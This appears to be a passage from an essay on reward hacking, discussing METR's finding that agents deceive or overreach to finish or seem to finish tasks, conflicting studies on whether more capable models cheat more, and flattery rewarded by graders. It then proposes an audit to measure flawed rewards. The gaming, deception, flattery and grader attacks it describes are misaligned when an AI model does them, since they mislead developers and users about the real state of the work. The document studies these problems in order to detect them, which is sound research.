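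METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to finish it. But it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The documented cases therefore give little support to the claim that most reward hacking today is caused by policies that already had their own goals.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the coding company Cursor which found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found that they generally do, except for Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less. Demski and Garrabrant predicted that adversarial failures would appear last, as optimisation gets stronger. The more elaborate exploits of 2026 are compatible with that prediction, but these comparisons neither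 confirm nor refute it.

"Dominate" could refer to the number of flawed rewards, the number of answers they affect, or the harm they do. A preference for flattery can alter millions of conversations without any strategy on the model's part, but a single attack on another company's computers may do more harm.

Developers could estimate the first of these quantities by extending OpenAI's goblin audit. They could pick features of answers at random, such as words, layouts, tones and kinds of claim, rather than starting from a complaint. For each feature, they could compare the rewards for answers to the same task with and without it. People would then judge whether the rewarded features made the answers better. This audit would miss attacks on graders, which show up in an agent's actions, so developers would also need to review a random sample of rewarded runs from their coding environments.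 Together the two samples would give a first idea of how common each kind of error is, including errors that people don't find interesting enough to report.
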